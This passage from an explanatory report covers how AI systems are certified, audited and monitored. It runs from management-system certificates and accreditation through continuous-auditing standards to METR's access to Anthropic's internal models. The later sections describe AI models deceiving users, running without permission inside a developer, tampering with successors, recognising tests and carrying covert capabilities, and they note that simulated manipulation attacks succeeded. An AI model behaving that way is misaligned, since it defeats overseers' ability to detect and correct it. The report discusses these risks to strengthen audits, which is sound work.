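| ISAE 3000 report | Whether a statement about the system or its controls meets stated criteria | Whether those criteria suit the employer's own use |

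### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show conformity with the AI Act

The management certificate doesn't settle a company's legal duties, though many companies would like it to. It can't replace the conformity assessment, because nobody has checked the software against the Act's requirements on data, human oversight or accuracy.

It doesn't show that a company meets the Act's quality management requirements either. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for that purpose, partly because of its concept of risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages risks according to its own objectives. It has to consider the effects on people, but has a lot of freedom to decide which risks to accept. The recruitment company might find that its software often overlooks applicants who took parental leave, calculate that few of them will ever sue, and accept the risk. Under the Act, it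 has to reduce risks to applicants' fundamental rights whether or not they cost the company anything. The European standard EN 18286 is meant to close this gap, though only for quality management.

The work that goes into the certificate is still useful. A company that already keeps a risk register, records of its data and minutes of internal audits can reuse them in its file for the authorities.

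### The German security office's AIC4 and A5

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has written criteria for ISAE 3000 reports, called the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4). The catalogue is meant for customers who use machine learning that runs on a provider's computers, such as an insurer that rents speech recognition. These customers can't inspect the provider's safeguards themselves.

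AIC4 extends C5, the office's general catalogue for cloud services. For example, C5 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4 adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI. A customer therefore normally needs both reports. The AI criteria apply from development to operation and cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias.

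Some of the criteria cover less than these headings suggest. BSI has no mandate to judge ethical questions, so AIC4 deals with bias only where it affects information security. An insurer whose speech recognition works badly for people with a regional accent can't rely on the report to settle whether that is fair. An AIC4 audit also doesn't establish whether the provider handles personal data lawfully. The provider itself analyses whether its service needs explanations, then takes measures based on that analysis. BSI considers it an open question how far explainability and robustness can be audited. Its solution is to have the report document the provider's decisions and their limits, so that customers can see them and disagree.

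BSI acknowledges that the existence of an AIC4 report proves little. Customers still have to decide whether the service is secure enough for their purpose, and they bear the remaining risk. BSI doesn't choose the auditors, receive the reports or review them. No procedure exists for certifying that a provider meets AIC4, so a report does not make a service "BSI-certified". Because international work on test criteria is still changing quickly, BSI has also decided not to update the catalogue.

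In July 2026, the office published the draft of a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the framework is for organisations along the whole AI value chain, including those that only operate a system. Its first criteria form a baseline module that doesn't depend on the technology or the application. The audit method again follows C5 and ISAE 3000. The draft, available only in German, was open for public comment until 31 August 2026.

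A baseline meant for every application can hardly set an error limit for a particular one. For the CV software, someone would still have to decide how many good applicants it may overlook. A customer who receives an A5 report should also ask which version of the criteria the auditor used, since auditors adopted the framework quickly. The security consultancy usd, which welcomed the draft and promised to take part in the consultation, lists A5 among the frameworks it uses in the AI audits it sells.

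### The joint programme of the TÜV organisations

On 26 November 2026, Germany's TÜV organisations announced that their first joint programme for certifying AI systems would begin regular operation in 2027. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* presents the programme as a way for companies to prove which quality and safety requirements their systems meet in a specific use. TÜV AI.Lab, founded in 2023, developed the procedures.

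Customers can choose between three modules, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes:

- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems that aren't high-risk.
- AI Risk Coverage concerns the risks of a specific use. The assessors read documents and visit the provider to see how it limits those risks.
- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs.

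A company whose CV software has passed AI Risk Coverage has shown assessors how it controls the risk of unfair rankings, but the assessors haven't necessarily measured the rankings. With AI Assurance, a buyer still has to ask which properties the assessors chose to test. Software that passed a robustness test may handle misspelt CVs well and still disadvantage women. Hesse says a certificate has to make clear what the assessors checked. None of the modules replaces the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

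Three partners took part in the pilot phase: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of the state of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector. TÜV-Verband, the TÜV organisations' association, calls the pilot phase a success. Hesse reports that the final criteria have yet to incorporate its lessons, so in late November an outsider couldn't yet judge how strict they would be. The coverage also includes no pilot results, such as whether any of the three systems failed a check and what its developers then changed. Those details would be useful because a pilot that found no problems could mean either that the systems were excellent or that the tests were easy.

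The association supports its launch with a survey of 1,009 people by the polling company forsa. Of those surveyed, 73% considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. When asked whom they trusted most to test AI for safety, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose the manufacturers. The association's members sell the tests, but the figures are still good evidence of demand. The survey didn't measure whether the certificates deserve that trust.

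TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, Johannes Kepler University Linz and a research centre in Hagenberg, has the same interest. In September 2026 it urged companies not to wait for future certification programmes. In APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), it advertises every step from a first assessment through gap analysis and technical inspection to a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA. It adds that experts from its circle help to write the standards for the AI Act. These experts probably know the subject better than almost anyone, but they come from an organisation that earns more if companies have more to certify. A customer who has paid for the gap analysis will also expect to pass.

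Germany has quality marks and standards besides these. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes a voluntary standard and an online testing portal that the MISSION KI project presented for systems below the high-risk threshold. To compare two products with different marks, a buyer would have to read both sets of criteria, which few buyers will do.

### From auditor to accreditation body

Certifiers have to follow standards too. An auditor works for a certification body, and an accreditation body checks whether the certification body is competent and impartial. The standard the accreditation body applies depends on the kind of certificate.

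Bodies that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. Since July 2025, an AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, has set additional requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The British Standards Institution says in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that the supplement is needed because this certification market is new and its auditors need specific competence criteria. An auditor experienced in factory quality systems, for example, may not know that a test set can leak into the training data. IEC (2025) classes the certification of AI management systems as a third-party activity, so a consultant acting for the company can't do it. ISO/IEC 42006 can also serve as the basis for accreditation (ISO/IEC, 2025).

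Product certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards, describes a European document on how that standard could apply to high-risk AI and where existing schemes have gaps. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) is a more specific draft framework for designing certification schemes for AI systems, and its comment period ran until 3 November 2026.

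Accreditation bodies, which check certifiers, follow ISO/IEC 17011. Under EU law, each member state has at most one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the certifiers. In Germany this is DAkkS. Its assessors read a certifier's procedures and case files, check its staff's qualifications, and observe some of its audits. Accreditation bodies from other European countries evaluate DAkkS.

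Firms can issue most voluntary certificates without being accredited, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an unaccredited firm can look much the same as one from an accredited firm. Accreditation also has a defined scope, so a certifier accredited for environmental management may not be accredited for AI. A careful buyer therefore looks up the certifier in the accreditation body's register and checks which standards its accreditation covers.

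Notified bodies under the AI Act also need a designation from a public authority. In a statement to the German parliament, BSI (2026) welcomed the plan for it to authorise the bodies that assess high-risk biometric systems, such as the stadium's face recognition. The office would then check the assessors of these systems, while for some other AI audits it would write the criteria without checking the auditors.

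Accreditation is a good defence against incompetence but a weaker one against a competent auditor who goes easy on a client. Assessors from the accreditation body mostly see the certifier's own files, and auditors will be thorough when they know they are being observed. The assessors don't normally retest the AI system, so they may accept a well-prepared file even if the product is faulty.

The AI company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays fees to the accreditation body. A German certifier can't easily switch to a more lenient accreditor, because DAkkS has no domestic competitor. But the AI company can choose among several certifiers, and it has an incentive to prefer one known for being quick and pleasant to work with.

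### The PIP breast implants

A case from medical devices shows that certification can fail even when every link in this chain looks sound. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide. From 1997, its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, one of the German TÜV companies, which assessed PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents. Those documents specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

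According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff therefore knew when to hide the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. The French authorities discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

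Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was fraudulently using unapproved silicone. The Court decided that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards patients. The company maintained that it had done its job properly and that PIP had deceived it too.

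TÜV Rheinland was an experienced body with an official designation, and the papers it reviewed described an acceptable implant, but the implants being sold were different. An unannounced visit to the storeroom, or a laboratory test of a few implants bought from a clinic, would have been much more likely to expose this than another review of the quality manual. EU lawmakers drew the same conclusion, and the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

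### Changing who pays: the Gujarat experiment

PIP is a single case of fraud, and the certifier may have failed for reasons unrelated to its fees. Better evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator. For about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.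 The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers had measurements repeated there too, so that they could check the accuracy of the auditors' readings in both groups.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their exhaust, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. In response, the factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

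Audit firms that worked in both groups became more truthful about the factories assigned to them but kept understating pollution at the factories that had hired them. The same people produced both kinds of report with the same instruments, so training or a stricter competence test would have helped little. This is the strongest reason to doubt that accreditation alone can make certificates reliable.

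The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the treatment combined random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and, later, a bonus for accuracy. Perhaps the repeat measurements alone would have been enough to make auditors report honestly. A certification scheme that copied only the central fund might not get the same results.

### Which lessons transfer to AI?

Repeat testing looks the easiest to copy. A scheme could have a second certifier retest a random tenth of all certified systems. If a lenient certifier wrongly passes 20 systems a year, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of them is retested. The scheme would have to publish disagreements between certifiers, or at least suspend certifiers who have too many.

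But a pollution limit is a number in a regulation, and engineers measure particulates with a standard method, so if two auditors disagree about a chimney, at least one is wrong. Two auditors of the CV software could reach opposite verdicts in good faith by using different measures of fairness, as in the benefits office's case. A lenient auditor of AI systems can accept a convenient metric without falsifying anything. Retests therefore work only if the scheme first specifies the metric, the threshold and how to draw the test cases.

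The remedy for PIP's trick carries over more directly, and software makes part of it easier. An auditor can compute a digital fingerprint of the model when testing it and later check, without notice, whether the model customers use has the same fingerprint. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. Announced checks are even less useful than they were at PIP, because swapping models takes seconds and doesn't require hiding barrels, as PIP had to.

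Changing who pays the auditor is harder when the certificate is voluntary. Gujarat's factories had to be audited, but an AI company that dislikes its assigned auditor can go without the certificate or buy a different one. Random assignment could also send a specialist in medical images to examine a chatbot, so it would have to be limited to qualified certifiers, and there may be few of them.

The joint TÜV programme could still collect the fees centrally, assign each application to a qualified TÜV company at random and have another company repeat some of the tests. Several organisations will apply the same criteria, which removes one obstacle to this arrangement. The companies would no longer compete for those clients by being agreeable. They might not accept this, since each would also lose the chance to keep its best customers.

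## How can an audit stay valid when the system changes?

An auditor can compare fingerprints to confirm that customers use the model that passed the test. But developers may retrain a model every month, and even an unchanged model can become less accurate as its users and data change.

The insurer's language model described in an earlier section sorted 299 test letters without an error. That result applies to only one model version, one set of instructions and one kind of letter.

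| What changes | Example at the insurer | Would a fingerprint of the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The insurer trains the model further on last year's letters | Yes |
| Base model | The supplier replaces the model behind its service | Only if the supplier gives access to the weights |
| Prompt or tool | A developer rewrites the instructions or connects the customer database | No |
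| Users | The insurer takes over a company that insures farms | No |
| Drift | A hailstorm triples the number of letters about damaged cars | No |

If the insurer changed the instructions every week and repeated the test each time, its experts would have to check more than 15,000 letters a year. It therefore has to know which changes need a full reassessment and which ones it can cover with automatic checks.

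### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

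Suppose the company that sells the CV-ranking software retrains its model every three months. If the original assessment covered this retraining and the tests each new version must pass, the company doesn't need a new assessment each time. It does need one if it switches to another supplier's language model without having planned for this and the switch affects accuracy. An employer that adapts the software to choose staff for redundancy changes the software's purpose, and can take on the provider's duties as a result.

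A plan for regular retraining needs to compare every version with the one originally assessed. If it instead allows each version to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall by four points over four rounds of retraining without violating the plan. Under internal control, the provider also judges for itself whether a change is substantial.

The definition concerns changes to the system, so drift alone doesn't trigger a new assessment. The Act deals with drift through post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and check that the system still complies. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, but the Act lets the provider choose the metrics.

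### One metric in the ETSI procedure

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a procedure for automating much of this work. ETSI is one of the three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. According to *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* by Fraunhofer FOKUS, which helped to write the specification, it is the first for tracking regulatory requirements for AI continuously and automatically. The specification is voluntary and isn't a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

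Suppose a company sells software that looks for hip fractures in X-rays, and a group of hospitals uses it. One metric could go through the procedure like this:

| Step | What the provider does | Fracture software |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Collects the requirements from laws, standards and its own policies | The AI Act requires appropriate accuracy |
| Turning requirements into metrics | Identifies risks, then sets metrics, limits and ways to measure them | Risk: missed fractures in patients aged 80 and over. Metric: the false-negative rate, meaning the share of their fractures that the model misses. Limit: 10% |
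| Collecting evidence | Has programs gather results on a schedule and after every new model release | Each month, a program compares the model's results with the final diagnoses of about 100 such fractures |
| Assessing it | Has software compare the results with the limits | In March, the model missed 15 of 100 fractures, which sets off an alarm |
| Reporting and follow-up | Updates the conformity status, corrects the fault and measures again | The software loses its status, radiologists read these patients' X-rays first, and the company looks for the cause |

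ETSI requires the provider to justify each limit based on the system's intended use. The provider must also state how often it measures, how long it keeps the evidence and what makes the measurement uncertain. All this goes in a configuration file that the monitoring software reads directly. Stakeholders review and approve the file before the first cycle.

The alarm's reliability depends on the size of the measurement window. If the model's true miss rate stays at 5%, the measured rate will exceed the limit by chance in about 1.2% of months, which means a 13% risk of at least one false alarm a year. If the true rate rises to 15%, the first monthly check has a 90% chance of detecting the change. A single hospital with ten such fractures a month would get a false alarm in 9% of months, so the company should pool results across hospitals.

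ETSI reports no trial on a real system. Both of its worked examples concern invented companies, and in one, the team weakens the requirement by turning it into a metric. A customer support assistant must not put any personal data in plain text in its answers or logs, but the metric allows this in 0.5% of them. The measured rate is 0.3%, so the system counts as conformant. With 20,000 answers a month, that could mean 60 leaks. The team reasonably tolerates a small rate because its scanner raises false alarms, but a scanner can also miss leaks. If it finds only half of them and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, above the limit.

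The same evidence can serve three kinds of assessment. In self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records the conformity status. In third-party assessment, an outside body reaches its own conclusion from results the provider shares. In certification, an accredited body audits the report and the evidence behind it, then issues or revokes a certificate. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that the certifier's software could renew or revoke automatically, so buyers would not have to rely on a two-year-old test. But the software could revoke a certificate because of chance variation in one month's results, so a person should confirm the result first.

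### A drift test, and labels that arrive late

ETSI's other example monitors a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. It uses the Population Stability Index (PSI), which measures how far the current inputs differ from the training data. The team divides the inputs into groups and adds up one term for each group:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is the group's share of the training data and *a* is its share now. At the bank from the first section, the share of under-25s rose from about 1% to 20%. The term for under-25s is 0.19 × ln(20), or 0.57. The term for everyone else is −0.19 × ln(0.80/0.99), or 0.04. The two terms sum to a PSI of 0.61. By the rule of thumb that ETSI cites, values below 0.1 indicate stability and values above 0.25 indicate major drift. The bank could have run this test before any of its young borrowers defaulted.

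PSI doesn't require labels, because it compares only inputs. *Trustworthy AI Operations*, a white paper from Fraunhofer IAIS (Fink, Helmer et al., 2026), recommends other tests that work without labels. For numerical inputs such as income, it suggests the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It recommends such tests for detecting both changes in the inputs and changes in how inputs relate to outcomes, but they can miss the second kind. If interest rates double, a test of applicants' ages and incomes may find nothing even though more applicants will default.

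To detect that change, the bank needs to know who repaid, but its current default rate describes loans it granted two years ago. It could count missed payments in the first three months as an early sign, although some borrowers who miss them will catch up.

Late labels can also make recent results look too good. Suppose the fracture software misses 15 of 100 fractures in March. Radiologists spot nine of them the same day, but the other six are found only when the patients return in pain within the next six weeks. At the end of March, the company knows of 94 fractures and nine misses, a rate of 9.6%, and no alarm goes off. Waiting six weeks to calculate the rate would delay the discovery of a real problem, so the company should publish a preliminary rate and correct it later.

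Another problem is that retraining a model to correct drift can lower the measured drift without improving the forecasts. In ETSI's example, the PSI reaches 0.27 against a limit of 0.20, and the team plans to retrain the model on recent data. The PSI will then fall almost automatically, because the recent data become the new reference. The team should also compare the forecasts with actual sales, which it can do within a week or so.

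### Records from the development pipeline

Monitoring can show that a result has changed, but auditors need development records to find out why. Many teams already use machine learning operations (MLOps), a set of practices for building, testing, releasing and monitoring models with as much automation as possible. Fink and colleagues want teams to produce audit records as part of this work. The records they propose are a short profile of the system, a datasheet, diagrams of its components and data flows, a catalogue of metrics, and decision records.

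A decision record states who decided what, why, and which other decisions depend on that decision. In the white paper's fictional example, a team worries that its system could disadvantage some groups of people. It decides to examine the training data, the training process and the model's outputs for bias, and links the record of this decision to a separate record for each of the three. If the team later retrains the model on new data, an auditor can follow these links to see which decisions the team should reconsider. The metric catalogue also helps, because a team that uses the same metric in testing and in operation can compare the results directly.

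BITMARCK, an IT company that serves more than 80% of Germany's statutory health insurers, has tried the method. It divides projects into six phases, assigns decision records to each, and lets a team move on only when it has completed a checklist. A team starting a project tested the guide first, with close support, and other teams followed. A data scientist there says the records were "an enormous amount of work" at first but easier in the next phase, when the team could build on its earlier answers.

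BITMARCK warns that teams who complete their decision records late may use them merely to justify choices they have already made. An auditor can check for this by comparing the date of each record with the dates of the code changes it was supposed to guide.

The white paper calls the method effective, but its evidence is mainly users' experience of the documentation. It gives no figures on faults found or audit time saved, and a BITMARCK employee wrote the account. It also describes no case in which monitoring detected drift in a running system.

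### Continuous checks for thousands of agents

AI agents make continuous auditing harder. These programs carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software, and a company can run many short-lived copies at once. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes attaching a standard check to each agent. In cybersecurity, "posture" means how well an organisation's controls are working at a given time.

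TAIP reduces all evidence to passes and failures and arranges it in a tree. Each test contributes to the score for a risk, the risks contribute to the score for a claim about the system, and the results for many systems combine into one result for the organisation. Every level has its own weights and minimum score. A company can change its policies without redesigning the calculation, which would let the method scale.

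The worked example concerns an invented firm with 2,000 staff that uses the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent it built itself. Four tests of data protection give a weighted score of 85%. Three tests of resistance to manipulation give 77%, below the minimum of 80%, partly because three of ten simulated attacks succeeded. Data protection counts for 60% of the total and resistance to manipulation for 40%, so the overall score is 81.8%. This is just above the required 80%, and the system gets the status "Green with Exceptions".

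This average is a poor way to judge security, because an attacker needs only one weak point. With a data protection score of 90%, the system would have stayed green even if half the attacks had succeeded. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that aggregation can dilute failures, but respond that TAIP records each failure and requires the firm to fix it. However, a manager responsible for hundreds of systems may look only at the colours. It would be safer if no system could be green while failing on a critical risk.

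TAIP also scored higher than 13 existing frameworks on readiness for continuous assurance, but its developers designed the scale. They don't report any real organisation using TAIP.

### Blind spots and quiet alarms

Continuous auditing covers only what someone has decided to measure. ETSI accepts a requirement only if the provider can derive metrics from it and check it continuously. A monthly figure cannot easily show whether radiologists understand the fracture software's limits. If a provider accepts a risk instead of reducing it, that risk drops out of the assessment, so nobody would notice if it grew.

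Even in certification, the audited provider defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and operates the measuring software. An outside auditor can object to the metrics, but may not notice that the software has stopped receiving data from one hospital. To test whether the alarm works, the auditor can feed in a copy of the logs in which the model misses 15 of 100 fractures.

Staff may also loosen the alarm rules until the alarms stop. A system with 40 metrics, each with the same false-alarm rate as the fracture metric, will produce five or six false alarms a year. A team tired of them might raise the limit for missed fractures from 10% to 15%. If the true rate then rises to 15%, the chance of detecting it in the first month is 43%, down from 90% under the old limit. The team could instead wait for three bad months in a row, which would almost eliminate false alarms. But before anyone responded,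 the model would miss about 30 more fractures than it would at a miss rate of 5%.

ETSI requires stakeholders to approve the configuration again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. It doesn't mention changes to a limit alone, so a certifier should insist on approving those too, and on seeing the old limit next to the new one.

Periodic reviews can cover many of these gaps. Once a year, outside auditors could draw a random sample of X-rays, have radiologists read them without seeing the model's results, and interview the staff who use the model. They could also review every accepted risk and every changed limit. Some events should trigger an immediate review, such as a new base model, a new type of X-ray machine, a serious incident or a cluster of complaints.

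Annual reviews alone would be too slow. A fault that appears at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average, so at ten additional misses a month, the model would miss about 60 more fractures. ETSI, Fink and colleagues, and Lupo and colleagues have not tested whether combining automatic checks with deep reviews finds more faults than either alone. The combination is still the most sensible choice, because auditors can use each review to improve the monitoring. For example, if they find that the model often misses fractures next to artificial hips, the company can add that miss rate to its monthly checks.

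## How much must an auditor see, and can the evidence be trusted?

Auditors who review a monitoring system once a year can find its gaps only if the company lets them see enough. If the maker of the hip fracture software gave its auditors only a login, they could upload X-rays and look at the results, but they couldn't find out that somebody had raised the limit for missed fractures or that one hospital had stopped sending data.

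### Queries, model internals and records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and observe the outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model itself, including its weights and the intermediate values it calculates. Outside-the-box access covers the code, data and documentation, details of how the company uses the model, and the results of the company's own tests.

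Queries can prove that a fault exists. Suppose an auditor sends the CV-ranking software two CVs that differ only in a year of parental leave, and the one with the leave ranks twenty places lower. The auditor can report this without knowing how the software works.

It is much harder to show by queries that a fault doesn't exist than that one does. Suppose recruitment software reads 30 yes-or-no facts from each CV and makes a serious mistake only if ten of them have particular values. If each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, one random CV in 1,024 triggers the mistake. An auditor who sends 1,000 random CVs has a 38% chance of missing it. If the mistake depends on 20 facts instead of ten, the auditor will almost certainly miss it. Such a rare mistake may hardly matter in ordinary recruitment, but it matters if an applicant can trigger it on purpose.

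An auditor who has a neural network's weights can calculate which small change to an input would move the output most, make that change and repeat. This usually finds failures much faster than guessing. Casper and colleagues add that white-box access lets auditors study how a model arrives at its output, and train it further to see what else it could do. But an auditor who has the weights may not understand them. Berghoff and colleagues thought interpretability was among the areas where test methods needed the most work.

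Some faults are visible only in the records. An auditor could not have learned from queries or weights that the bank's training data came from loans granted in branches. It also matters who selects the records. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of its model at work, and the model deceives a user in 20 of them. An auditor who picks 1,400 transcripts at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, but nobody can calculate that chance if the company does the picking.

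Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors have to disclose their access and methods, because readers can't interpret the results without them. A report of "no serious faults found" is weak evidence if the auditors had only a week of queries, and much stronger if they had three months with the weights, the training records and the staff.

### Why the most capable models are the hardest case

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have more to keep secret than a bank does. Their training methods would be valuable to competitors, and their model weights would be useful to criminals. Their models can also cause harm before anyone outside the company has used them.

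Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of such a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is insufficient. First, developers use new models internally long before release, and during that time a model could run without permission inside the company or tamper with its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

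Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing the final version of the model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees. It had an interest in this conclusion, because it was preparing to offer that service. The argument is still sound, because nobody can learn how a developer responds to alarms by sending prompts to its model.

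Developers had already started to give outside auditors a little more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the American non-profit examine their most capable internal models. The access included raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

### Four levels of assurance

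Two audits of the same company can differ so much in depth that their conclusions are hard to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Access, and what the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
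| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and depends less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, as well as what the system does | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
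| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Doesn't take even the company's honesty for granted | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The PIP breast implants, whose filling didn't match the documents, show why honesty needs a separate level. An AI company could likewise show its auditors a monitored model while running another on computers it never mentioned. To rule this out, the auditors would have to account for all the company's computing power. If they could account for only 90% of it, they wouldn't know what had run on the rest.

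Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to choose their own metrics instead of confirming the company's. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence the report's conclusions.

The levels are a useful label for how much an auditor saw, but they don't measure whether the auditor's methods work. A team with complete access could still run a poor test. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that carry out such assessments, so they would benefit if companies followed the advice. But recommending AAL-1, the best their field already offered, would have been more convenient for them than recommending AAL-2.

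### The European code of practice and the TÜV association

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and companies can use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign this chapter commit to testing these models themselves and also having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them.

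The commitment has two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot while there are few evaluators. The code is also voluntary, and an evaluation of a model covers less than an audit of the company that runs it.

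On 21 September 2026, Germany's TÜV association, TÜV-Verband, called for legally required tests of frontier models before they go on the market. Authorities, or independent testing organisations with a public mandate, would carry out the tests. The association also asked for more resources for the Commission's AI Office and for Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin. Its white paper with TÜV AI.Lab, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, adds that public bodies and testers need to build expertise, and calls for a binding international framework.

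Unlike the voluntary code, a public mandate would prevent developers from choosing a lenient tester. The association's members would be obvious candidates to do the testing. However, a test before market launch comes too late for the dangers that most worry Apollo Research, because a company could use a risky model internally for months without ever offering it for sale.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

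Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks its Claude models pose. METR reviewed several of these reports in 2026 with different degrees of access, so comparing the reviews shows what an auditor gains by seeing more.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report that deals with AI taking over research and development. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR had some non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research in key fields.

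The next review concerned misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic supports its view of this risk with eight claims, much like an assurance case. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

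Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had been low in July. Yet they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These judgements are compatible because they based the first mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

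The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it would give METR much deeper access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks at Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can no longer veto what METR publishes but can still require some redactions.

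Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Evaluators should have expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but METR has the deepest access.

### What the public could not read

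METR published two more documents on 5 November, after an assessment in which it saw extensive internal data. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

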